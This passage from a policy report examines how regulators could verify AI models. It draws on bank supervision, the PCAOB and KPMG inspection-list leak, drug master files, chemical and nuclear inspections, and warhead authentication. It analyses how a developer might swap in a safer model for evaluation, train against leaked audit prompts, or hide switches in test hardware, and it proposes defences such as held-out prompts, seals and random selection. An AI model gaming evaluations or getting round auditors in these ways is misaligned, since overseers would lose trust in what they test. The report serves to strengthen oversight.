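|---|---|---|
| EU | Commission access to information, code, weights and hosting systems | In force; information requests sent |
| California | Published frameworks and incident reports | In force |
| New York | Published frameworks and incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Annual independent audits | Audits start in 2028 |
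| United States, federal | Proposed government access to weights; proposed licences for evaluators | Not passed |
| United Kingdom | No right of access to models | Testing depends on agreement |

*Guardrails for growth*, a House of Commons committee report (November 2026), pointed out that Britain lacks both statutory access to models and independent verification. Parliament could close the first gap by giving the AI Security Institute a right to test models, but the institute would still need a way to verify what the developers gave it.

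### Which model, and whose territory

Suppose the Commission orders the developer in the running example to provide the model it plans to release, and the developer connects the inspectors to the safer version instead. The order makes this substitution an offence, but it does not by itself help the inspectors tell which model they are testing.

Legal powers could give inspectors more ways to check whether the model they are given is the one being released. Inspectors with employee-level access could look at the developer's internal records of training runs, see which file the release team is testing, and ask engineers about both. To deceive them, the developer would have to falsify several sets of records and rely on more people to keep quiet. But a regulator's order would not supply the techniques still missing for the highest level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues proposed.

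Regulators also have less power over companies based abroad. The EU can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, and a foreign developer has to appoint a representative there. But the weights, the servers and most of the engineers may be in California, where European officials have no authority to search a building. If the developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it or keep its model out of the European market. The strength of these threats depends on how much the company earns in Europe, and they are weak against a company that keeps its best model for its own staff.

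A developer may also face contradictory orders. In September 2026, companies withheld new models from British testers for 17 days at the White House's request. If a British law had required access, they would have had to either break it or refuse the White House. The American government could make refusing Britain the easier choice by forbidding the export of weights. Giving testers remote access to servers in the United States would avoid exporting the weights, but the developer would remain the host.

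### When a penalty deters substitution

Because inspectors may fail to notice a substitution, the law depends on making it a bad gamble. A developer that cares only about money will supply the right model if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the authority detects and punishes the substitution, *F* is the penalty, and *G* is what the developer gains by cheating.

Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, so its maximum fine under the AI Act is €600 million. An honest evaluation would reveal a problem that takes two months to fix, and the delay would cost €120 million in profit. The developer could avoid that loss by supplying a safer version for evaluation. Cheating stops being profitable on average when *p*, the chance of receiving the maximum fine, exceeds 120/600, or 20%. If the chance is only 10%, the expected fine is €60 million, and the developer gains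 an average of €60 million by cheating.

The likely fine may be much lower than the maximum. If the developer expects to pay a quarter of the maximum, or €150 million, the chance of punishment has to exceed 80%. But the Commission can also withdraw the model from the market. If withdrawal would cost the developer €600 million on top of the full fine, a chance of just over 10% is enough.

A substitution can also be detected after the evaluation. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission has five years to fine a developer for a breach, and steps in its investigation can restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. If there is an independent 5% chance each year that a former employee or a leaked document exposes the substitution in time, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%, slightly more than the 20% needed in the first case. The AI Office has opened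 a channel for whistleblowers, and under the Code of Practice, one sign of a healthy company is that it does not retaliate against staff who report serious risks to the authorities. Both probably raise *p* more than a few extra inspectors would, since many of the developer's employees would know which model the inspectors had seen.

The threat of a fine is weaker for a company with small turnover. If turnover is below €500 million, 3% of it is less than €15 million, so the maximum fine is the fixed €15 million. A well-funded company with a powerful model and few customers might gain far more than that by releasing the model early.

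Most American penalties are too low to work this way. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a company stood to gain around $120 million from a false statement, a single fine of this size would not deter it even if detection were certain, though the damage to its reputation might. The daily penalty in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would take about four months to reach $120 million.

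The calculation also assumes that employees share the company's incentives. The AI Act's fines for these breaches fall on the company, so a manager whose bonus depends on the release date may gain from a substitution and leave before the fine is imposed. A developer that wants to avoid fines has to monitor its own staff, for instance by requiring two people from different teams to confirm which model the inspectors will receive.

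## Confidential inspection of banks, accounting firms and medicines

The EU could not enforce its rules on AI developers until August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well its powers work. Governments have inspected banks, accounting firms and medicine makers for much longer, and these businesses also have secrets that could ruin them or help a competitor if disclosed. In each field, the same legal authority can normally punish both the inspector and the inspected company. The table describes American practice.

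| | Banks | Accounting firms | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main secrets | Borrowers' affairs, and the examiners' opinion of the bank | Clients' finances, and the list of audits that inspectors will read | How a supplier makes an ingredient |
| Who sees them | Government examiners | The audit regulator's inspectors | Reviewers and factory inspectors |
| Where | Mostly at the bank | In the firm's offices and files | At the regulator and in the factory |
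| Penalty for an official who leaks | Up to a year in prison for naming borrowers | Dismissal and civil charges; fraud convictions did not last | Up to a year in prison |
| Evidence that the material is genuine | Other people's records of the same transactions | Files that the firm must close soon after each audit | Samples, production records and visits |

### Banks and their resident examiners

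The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the US Treasury, has supervised national banks since 1863. It examines small banks every 12 to 18 months and keeps teams of resident examiners at the largest ones. Examiners read loan files, question managers and give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure).

One reason for keeping a bank's rating secret, according to the OCC (2026), is that depositors might withdraw their money and bring the bank down if they learned that examiners doubted it. Another is that banks would hesitate to admit weaknesses, and examiners to criticise them, if the public might read the exchange. A bank therefore needs permission to disclose most supervisory information, even about itself. The Federal Reserve's definition of this information, in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), also covers anything derived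 from it. According to Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules*, a bank may show such material to its accountants and lawyers under certain conditions, but most other people who want access have to apply to the Federal Reserve's general counsel.

A statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Disclosure of information from a bank examination report* makes it a crime for a bank examiner to disclose borrowers' names or the collateral for their loans.

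These duties keep the findings from the public, so an AI audit that followed this approach would inform only the regulator. The OCC now thinks its rules are too secretive and make it hard for the public to judge its work. In 2026 it proposed letting banks share confidential supervisory information without permission in six situations, such as merger talks.

Examiners can test a bank's records because most of what a bank owns or owes also appears in someone else's records, such as a borrower's or a depositor's. A false entry in the bank's books can also bring up to 30 years in prison. An AI auditor has less to check a developer's records against, because outsiders rarely keep a matching record of what the developer trained.

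Resident examiners can still miss things when they don't know what to ask for. In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives. A US Senate inquiry later found that the bank had left the portfolio out of routine reports to the OCC, whose examiners worked inside the bank, and had answered requests for information with general assurances.

Critics also say that resident examiners grow too close to the bank. This criticism matters for AI because Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators drew partly on bank supervision. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to review its supervision. Beim found its staff too deferential to banks, and one employee said the problem had set in within their first three weeks on the job.

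Three years later the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. Segarra, who had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, said that managers had pressed for a softer finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied dismissing Segarra over the finding, and a judge threw out Segarra's lawsuit without a trial.

Regulators try to limit this closeness by moving lead examiners to another bank after some years, but each new examiner then has to learn how the bank works. Rotation would be harder for AI evaluators because there are few qualified people and only a handful of leading developers.

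### How inspectors examine an audit

Accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created this non-profit regulator in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, oversees the PCAOB.

In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a former lawyer at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), describes how the board inspects accounting firms. It inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year, and those with fewer at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and judge whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinions. The firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report.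 Unlike bank examiners, the PCAOB must publish a report on each inspection, but it keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm corrects the faults within a year.

Inspectors rely mainly on workpapers, the auditors' record of what they checked and concluded. In 2016, professional standards gave a firm 45 days after releasing an audit report to assemble the final file. The PCAOB has since shortened this to 14 days. A firm that knew which audits the PCAOB had chosen to inspect could use this time to improve the workpapers for only those audits.

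### The inspection plans that reached KPMG

KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, did this in 2016. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), whose facts the firm admitted, the PCAOB had found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected in 2013. KPMG then hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. Sweet brought the confidential list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect in 2015. KPMG had already closed nearly all the files and apparently altered none of them, but it used the list to prepare its auditors for the inspectors' questions.

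KPMG received the next list in time to act on it. Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector, was angry about missing a promotion. In March 2016 he phoned Cynthia Holder, a former colleague who had moved to KPMG, and read out the names of 13 clients. Senior KPMG staff ordered another review of the workpapers for seven banks on the list and suggested changes to the audit teams. To hide the purpose, one of them told colleagues that the firm was gathering information on all 35 banks in a routine monitoring programme.

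That year the inspectors did not criticize how KPMG had checked the banks' general allowances for bad loans, an area where KPMG had long been weak. They singled out two of the reviewed audits as unusually good. After the leak was discovered, the PCAOB inspected audits of ten other banks as replacements and found that six had deficiencies in how these allowances were checked.

If 60% of KPMG's bank audits had such faults, the chance that seven audits picked without warning would all pass is 0.4<sup>7</sup>, or about one in 600. But ten replacements are a small sample, and if the true rate were 30%, the chance would be 8%. So the numbers do not prove that the revisions improved the results, though the people involved clearly thought they did. One of them worried that if KPMG could not get the next list, the faults would return the following year and be hard to explain.

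KPMG got the next list in early 2017, while the audits were still under way. A KPMG partner became suspicious when she received a warning about an inspection. Her concerns reached the firm's management, and KPMG reported the leak to the PCAOB. The firm paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The PCAOB (2022) later fined KPMG's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the staff involved.

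### Leaked plans and leaked test questions

A list of planned inspections and a set of secret test questions are both samples, useful only if what the inspector checks represents what nobody checks. A developer that obtains an auditor's prompts can train its model to answer them well without making it safer on other prompts, much as KPMG improved seven banks' files without improving the other audits.

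The PCAOB's remedy, a fresh sample, would also work for AI. Suppose an auditor has 400 prompts, uses a random half in the main test, and reserves the rest on a separate system. If the model refuses 95% of the dangerous requests in the first half but only 70% in the second, the auditor would have good reason to suspect a leak, because a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. The auditor has to keep the reserved prompts from anyone who could leak the first half, and replace them after use.

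An enclave would not have stopped Wada from leaking the inspection lists. It can hide prompts from the developer during a test, but the people who wrote the prompts still know them, and some may want a job with the developer. Sweet and Holder went straight from the regulator to the firm it inspected. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend for AI auditors would have delayed such moves, but Wada leaked the lists while he still worked at the PCAOB.

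Criminal law proved a weaker deterrent than it first seemed. Prosecutors had treated the inspection plans as stolen property under wire fraud law. In a separate case in 2022, an appeals court ruled that a regulator's confidential plans were not property in this sense. The law firm King & Spalding reports that the government then conceded it had not proved its case against two of the KPMG defendants. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) adds that Holder had already served eight months in prison when a judge threw out the convictions. The OCC cites the same line of cases in proposing to drop its warning that misusing supervisory information may lead to criminal penalties.

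A private auditor's test set would be more likely to count as property because the auditor could sell its use. A government institute's questions might not qualify. A legislature could protect those questions by making disclosure itself an offence, as it has for the names of bank borrowers.

### When outsiders cannot check the inspector

Inspection results can also improve because the inspector has become more lenient. Among the four largest accounting firms, the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell from 26% in the 2023 inspections to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young, it fell from 28% in 2024 to 5% in 2025. Writing for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Kramer estimates the odds that the latest fall across all four firms was due to chance at one in 14,000.

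Kramer doubts that four firms improved so much at once, and suspects that the PCAOB's board or the SEC removed some findings after firms objected. The SEC had recently replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the PCAOB's budget. The reports also came out more than four months later than the year before, on dates spread over nine weeks. Kramer admits that this is speculation, and it will probably remain so because the law keeps draft reports and firms' objections secret. The PCAOB could not publish them even to disprove the suspicion.

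The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, also wants inspectors to make more use of firms' own assessments when choosing which audits to examine, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This could direct inspectors to riskier audits, but it would also let firms predict or influence the selection more easily. An AI regulator that chose its tests based on a developer's own risk report would face the same problem.

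Kramer suggests that a firm's clients ask to see what changed between the draft and the final report, and that Congress could demand the same. A similar right would let a parliamentary committee check whether an AI regulator had softened a report, without publishing the developer's secrets.

### Chinese audit papers

The PCAOB's powers were much less effective where another government could forbid a firm to cooperate. Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections* reports that mainland China and Hong Kong were the only places that refused PCAOB inspectors, citing national security and confidentiality. Many Chinese companies were still raising money from American investors using audits that American inspectors could not examine.

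Congress responded in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* explains that the board must decide whether a foreign authority is preventing it from inspecting firms completely. According to the legal publisher CCH, three consecutive years without complete access would originally have led the SEC to ban trading in the shares of companies that used those firms. Congress later reduced the period to two years.

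In August 2022 the PCAOB and the Chinese authorities signed an agreement that promised full access, "on paper" as its chair put it. The PCAOB then tested the promise. CFO Dive reported that more than 30 of its staff worked in Hong Kong from September to November, inspecting KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December the PCAOB announced that it had complete access, on three grounds listed in the Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB gains complete access audit firms China*:

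- It had chosen the firms and audits itself, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Its inspectors had seen complete workpapers and could keep what they needed.
- They could interview anyone who had worked on the audits.

An AI auditor could use much the same test. METR's investigators at OpenAI would have failed the first point, because OpenAI set the dates and selected the first batch of records.

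The access had consequences for the firms. The PCAOB published its first inspection reports on mainland and Hong Kong firms in May 2023, and that November it fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million (*All International Updates*). In the first reports, inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of eight audits, which suggests that they were seeing more than the firms' best files.

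The arrangement remains in dispute. Senator Rick Scott's office complains in a letter that the arrangement lets the Chinese government control access to auditors and withhold some kinds of information. In February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told senators that the PCAOB's new board would examine whether access was "robust", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). Roland (2026), in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, reports suspicions that China may be gaming the agreement.

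In October 2026 Logothetis spent four days in mainland China. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) describes the trip as part of an effort to preserve the agreement. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that Logothetis watched an inspection in Shanghai and was the first PCAOB head to visit the mainland in the four years since the agreement.

China had refused inspection for years on grounds of national security. The threat of losing access to American investors, rather than any new technology for protecting the papers, apparently changed its mind. A country that wants to inspect a foreign AI model would need a comparable threat.

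### Master files and factory visits

A tablet maker often buys the active ingredient from a supplier. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to know how the supplier makes it, because the process determines which impurities the ingredient may contain. But the supplier does not want to show its process to a customer who might copy it.

A supplier can use a drug master file to give secret details to the FDA without disclosing them to its customer. The supplier gives the customer a letter authorising the FDA to consult the file, which the agency reads when it reviews the customer's medicine. If reviewers find a fault, they explain it to the supplier and tell the customer only that there is one. The supplier also has to report later changes. The European version has a closed part for regulators and an open part for the customer, who is responsible for the finished medicine and needs to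 know enough to control its quality.

An AI developer could file the architecture, training history and hash of each released model with a regulator in the same way. A hospital buying a product built on the model could then rely on the regulator's review without seeing the file. A duty to report changes would make it an offence to switch models after the review without telling the regulator. The file would still contain only what the developer chose to include.

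Medicines regulators also face this problem, so they visit factories. FDA inspectors usually arrive at American plants without warning. They compare the process with the filed description, read the production record of each batch and take samples. If a factory refuses or delays an inspection, its products become illegal to sell in the United States. The FDA has traditionally announced visits to foreign factories in advance, but in 2025 it promised more surprise inspections abroad.

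Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic medicines, gave the FDA false data for years despite paper reviews and occasional visits. The case began when Dinesh Thakur, a former employee, reported the company in 2005. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in 2013 and agreed to pay $500 million.

The heparin scandal of 2008 was closer to model substitution. Heparin is a blood thinner extracted from pigs' intestines. Somebody in the Chinese supply chain had replaced some of the heparin with a cheaper chemical that passed the standard tests, and the FDA received reports of dozens of deaths. The FDA had not inspected the Chinese factory before allowing imports because it had mistaken the factory for another with a similar name.

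Chemists soon found the substitute by testing samples of the drug with more sensitive methods. An AI auditor who has neither a copy of the model nor an attested hash cannot go back and retest the same model when a better test becomes available. A sealed copy held in escrow would make this possible, but it would be another copy to guard.

### What AI auditing lacks

Regulators in all three regimes can punish companies by withdrawing the permission they need to do business: a bank's charter, an auditor's registration or a medicine's approval. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the PCAOB revoked the registration of a Hong Kong firm over its audit work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies. The PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases* lists notices of impending withdrawal to 97 firms in November 2026. O'Bannon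 (2026), in *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*, calls this the largest mass revocation in the PCAOB's history. However, the notices were for "delinquency", which probably means missing paperwork or fees rather than bad audits.

AI developers generally need no licence to train or run a model, and their auditors need none to inspect it. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors. It could revoke auditors' accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Kramer's account suggests such a body would also need protection from political pressure and from the firms it regulates.

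AI auditors also have less reliable records to work with. Law and professional standards specify what accounting firms must document, when they must close the file and how long they must keep it. The EU requires AI developers to keep technical documentation, but no settled standard sets out which training records they must preserve or when they must lock them against changes. Without one, even an inspector with full legal powers may find that the useful evidence no longer exists.

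Experienced staff may take the longest to acquire. The PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, even after a 9.4% cut (Atkins, 2026, *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*), and the PCAOB can recruit people who have spent years auditing companies under established standards. The EU's AI Office has about 40 people working on AI safety, and experts in that field still disagree about what makes a good test.

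### Copied papers and copied weights

Inspectors in all three fields hold copies of confidential records. The PCAOB can keep Chinese workpapers, and the FDA stores master files. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the OCC may share reports with other agencies, including foreign ones, and may order anyone holding its records to return them. A developer might reasonably object that a copy of its weights is not comparable to these records.

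A thief who copies a drug's master file still needs a factory and a regulator's approval to sell the drug. In 2003 an American court permanently barred a company from making oestrogens with a process stolen from Wyeth, the maker of the hormone drug Premarin. The order was useful because the company could not have sold the drug in secret. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only suitable computers, and can use the model privately in a country where no court will intervene.

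A model's weights may lose their commercial value sooner than an industrial secret. Wyeth had kept its manufacturing process secret since 1942, whereas competitors may overtake a leading AI model within a year or two. Losing some industrial secrets could therefore hurt the owner's profits more than losing one model's weights. But stolen weights may endanger other people for longer, because a model that is good at breaking into computers remains useful to criminals until their targets fix the flaws it can find.

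A leaked bank rating can do damage quickly, but governments can contain a bank run with deposit insurance and emergency loans, and they have no comparable way to contain a stolen model. Inspections of banks, accounting firms and medicines are therefore a better precedent for giving inspectors access to a model than for giving them its weights. A bank examiner has to read a loan file to assess the loan, but an AI auditor can run most tests while the weights stay with the developer.

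## Confidential inspection in arms control and telecoms

Unlike a bank and its examiner, two governments that inspect each other's weapons do not answer to the same courts. Neither can imprison the other's officials for lying or leaking, and either can stop cooperating if it accepts the consequences, as in the dispute over Chinese audit papers. Arms-control negotiators have therefore looked for procedures and devices that let inspectors check a claim without seeing the secret behind it. Britain and the United States later tried to check software from Chinese-owned companies they did not trust, with mixed results.

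### Managed access to chemical and nuclear sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends the inspectors, none of whom may be a national of either country. Because the site could be a pesticide factory with a secret process or a military base that has nothing to do with chemicals, the inspected state may hide some things under a negotiated procedure called managed access.

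The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the timetable. For a site that the state has never declared, the outer limits are:

| Time | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before the inspectors land | The state learns which site they want to see |
| 12 hours after they land | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 hours after | The inspectors reach the site's boundary |
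| 108 hours after | The inspectors get inside |

The state can therefore have five days between the warning and the inspectors' first look inside. During the later part of this period, inspectors watch the exits and may check departing lorries, but not people or private cars. These checks suit drums of nerve agent, but they would not stop an engineer from leaving an AI company with a 2-terabyte model on a drive in a coat pocket. The company could also swap one model for another in minutes.

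Before the inspectors enter, the state may take steps such as these:

- remove sensitive papers and log off computers
- cover equipment with shrouds
- limit the analysis of samples to whether certain listed chemicals are present
- let inspectors choose a set number of buildings instead of seeing them all

In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden does not involve a violation. It might lift part of a shroud, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It may not use secrecy to conceal a violation. The inspectors must assess in their report how much access and cooperation they received. The state can ask the inspectorate to keep unrelated secrets out of the report, but the inspectorate decides, whereas METR's contracts gave that decision to the developers.

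Random inspection works best against large violations. Suppose inspectors are allowed to check 10 randomly chosen buildings at a site with 40. If one building contains a forbidden workshop, they have a 25% chance of choosing it. If three do, the chance of choosing at least one of them rises to 59%. Similarly, an AI auditor allowed to check a random quarter of a developer's training records would probably notice repeated falsification but could easily miss a single false entry.

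No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention came into force, so these rules are better evidence of what governments will agree to than of what works.

Nuclear inspectors have used managed access much more. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reproduces the agency's model Additional Protocol, which widens inspectors' access beyond declared nuclear material. Inspectors normally have to give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the same site. A state may ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, but the arrangements must still let the agency obtain credible assurance that the location contains no undeclared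 nuclear work.

The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) gives an agreed route through a building as one example of managed access. The route avoids certain areas but still lets inspectors understand what the building is for. Pour Demain's instrumentation interface for enclaves, with its fixed list of requests, does something similar for a model.

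Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with cloths and collect soil, water or vegetation. Particles on a cloth may show that a facility handled highly enriched uranium, even after the operator has removed the equipment. If a developer swaps one AI model for another, the only comparable trace is in logs that the developer controls.

The IAEA's treatment of secret plant designs may be more useful for AI. If a state considers a design too sensitive to hand over, inspectors read it on the state's premises and leave it there under the agency's seal for later reference. An AI auditor could similarly seal a copy of the audited weights at the developer's offices. The auditor could then test the same weights again if a better method appeared, without creating a copy at another site. A seal reveals tampering but does not prevent it, so the developer could still destroy the copy, though the auditor would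 be able to tell.

These inspections depend on states' consent. By the end of 2025 the Additional Protocol was in force in 144 countries and for Euratom, the European nuclear community. Iran signed it in 2003 but has never brought it into force.

### What inspectors may remember

Managed access limits what inspectors see, and confidentiality rules govern how they handle what they learn. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may request only the information they need and may not record unrelated information they happen to learn. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see its confidential information. Photographs and plans needed for only one site can be kept locked up there.

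OPCW inspectors who leak confidential information face weaker penalties than bank examiners do. The director-general can discipline staff and, after a serious breach, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. The organisation accepts no liability for leaks by its staff. Under such rules, a developer whose weights leaked could not recover its losses from the inspectorate, and the courts able to try the inspector might be those of the country that wanted the weights.

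A government can also misuse an inspectorate without the inspectorate's consent. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations' weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, partly through equipment in the inspectors' remote camera system. Rules about what inspectors may write down do not protect against hidden functions in their instruments.

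### A measuring device that hides its measurements

Hidden functions matter most when the secret is the design of a nuclear warhead. American and Russian treaties have mainly limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which inspectors can count from outside. The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026. A future treaty might require each side to dismantle warheads. Inspectors would then need to know that the container holds a real warhead, not a fake that lets the owner keep the original.

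Radiation measurements could show inspectors whether a warhead is genuine, but would also reveal its design. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) notes that fear of such leaks has kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years.

An information barrier is a device that takes a measurement, analyses it internally and displays only the verdict. Britain and Norway built one together. Høibråten's *NWS and NNWS* (2011) describes a gamma-ray detector connected to a control unit, which shows a green light if the container holds fissile material and a red light if it doesn't. In trials, radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, by the two countries, describes a later version that was meant to determine whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes exceeded an agreed threshold.

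Each side has reason to fear a device that the other could have altered. A device built by the host (the warhead's owner) might show a green light for an object that isn't a warhead, and one built by the inspectors might record the measurements and leak them. Arms-control specialists therefore distinguish authentication from certification. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, defines authentication as the procedures for confirming that the equipment works as specified and that nobody has tampered with the results. Certification is the host's check that the equipment doesn't reveal secrets.

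The two checks interfere with each other. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) points out that certification can give the host close access to the device, perhaps without an inspector present, which is an ideal opportunity to tamper with it. After the device has measured a warhead, the host won't let inspectors take it away to examine it, because it may still contain secrets. Inspectors therefore have to do their most thorough checks before the measurement.

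Testing alone cannot show that an inspection device is trustworthy. Tolk warned of "hidden switches" that make a device work correctly during tests but give false results in use. Volkswagen's emissions software similarly behaved differently during tests. An AI auditor's enclave could have the same fault if a flaw in its software took effect only when the real weights were loaded.

### Joint design and random selection

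Britain and Norway responded by agreeing on a single design and building one prototype in each country. The engineers used cheap commercial parts and kept the device as simple as they could, so that specialists from both sides could understand all of it. Tolk also recommended giving both sides the source code and buying parts anonymously, so that an adversary could not prepare special ones.

Random selection makes tampering risky for the side that supplies the equipment. Suppose the host provides ten identical devices. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take the other nine apart in a laboratory. A host that has altered one device succeeds only if the inspectors choose that device for the measurement, a 10% chance. Otherwise they find the alteration in the laboratory. If the host has altered two, the inspectors are certain to take at least one of them apart.

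Britain and Norway tested these ideas in exercises with invented countries. In the first, Norway played a nuclear power dismantling a mock bomb, and British staff played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. They later swapped roles. In the 2010 exercise, the host insisted on supplying and operating the equipment for its own security, but agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection, according to UK government slides (2012). Høibråten reported that foreign inspectors could probably enter a high-security site under elaborate procedures, but that the visits disrupted normal work and some of the seals were unsuitable.

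The calculation for the ten devices assumes that the laboratory can recognise an altered one, which it often can't do with modern electronics. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that a digital device may contain millions of components, each too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Other researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose chips have much larger features.

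Kowitt and colleagues instead removed digital electronics. They built a barrier from about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, that technicians can test or X-ray one by one. A source sends pulses of neutrons through the object. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so their arrival time indicates their energy, and each isotope absorbs neutrons at particular energies. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive in two agreed time windows and displays the count on a row of lights. The sensitive raw signal passes through just 15 of the components. A foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam stops inspectors from working out the object's composition from the counts.

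The device distinguished highly enriched uranium plates from depleted uranium plates. This is a good demonstration, although plates are much simpler than a warhead. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could still substitute a doctored component during manufacture or shipping. They also leave open how to check the detector and cables, where the parts should come from, and how often to recertify the device. They expect the governments to negotiate at least some of these points.

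An AI model can't run on 500 components. A single Nvidia H100 has about 80 billion transistors, so neither an auditor nor a developer could inspect one in this way. But some parts of an audit need much simpler hardware. A device that closes an outgoing connection after a set number of bytes could probably be simple enough for both sides to examine, and it would enforce an output limit even if the enclave failed.

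### The 2014 zero-knowledge proposal

Another approach is to never record the secret. Glaser, Barak and Goldston set out this idea in 2012 in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* and developed it in a 2014 *Nature* article, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. They used marbles as an analogy to explain it.

Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. Suppose each bucket held 4,120 marbles and each bag holds 30. Bob counts 4,150 in both buckets. He knows that the bags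 are equal, but since he doesn't know the starting number, he learns almost nothing about how many marbles they held.

If the second bag holds only 25 marbles, Bob counts 4,150 and 4,145. To hide the difference, Alice would have to put five extra marbles in one bucket of a pair beforehand, and this works only if Bob leaves that pair uncounted, a 10% chance.

For warheads, neutron detectors replace the buckets. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads each detector with counts that together form the "negative" of a warhead's image. At a point where a real warhead would add 700 counts and the agreed total is 1,200, the host preloads 500. If the inspected warhead is genuine, every detector ends at about 1,200, and the inspectors see a blank picture. If someone has removed plutonium, more neutrons get through and the affected detectors end with a higher count.

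The inspectors also have a reference warhead that they believe to be genuine, and they decide at random which set of preloaded detectors to use on which object. A host with one fake can prepare a negative to match it, but there is only a 50% chance that the inspectors will pair the two. Over five rounds, the chance of going undetected every time falls to one in 32. A mismatched pair also produces a picture instead of a blank, and that picture may contain information about the real warhead, so the host can be sure of keeping its secret only if it doesn't cheat.

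Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes. Their detectors contained tiny droplets that turned into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there were no electronics to tamper with. They compared one matching object and four altered ones with the reference, and could confirm a match and recognise significant differences.

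They also calculated how often a cheat would escape. If there are *n* objects, including the reference, and the test misses a mismatch with probability *β*, a host presenting fakes escapes a single round with a probability of at most

1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*)

With ten objects and a 10% miss rate, a host that cheats has a 19% chance of going undetected. Philippe and colleagues thought that might be low enough to deter cheating, and further rounds would lower it.

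The method shows that an object matches the reference, but inspectors still need a reason to believe the reference is genuine, and better detectors cannot provide one. Høibråten called this the "initialisation problem". It closely resembles the identity gap in attestation, where a hash matches the developer's commitment but the developer may have committed to the wrong model.

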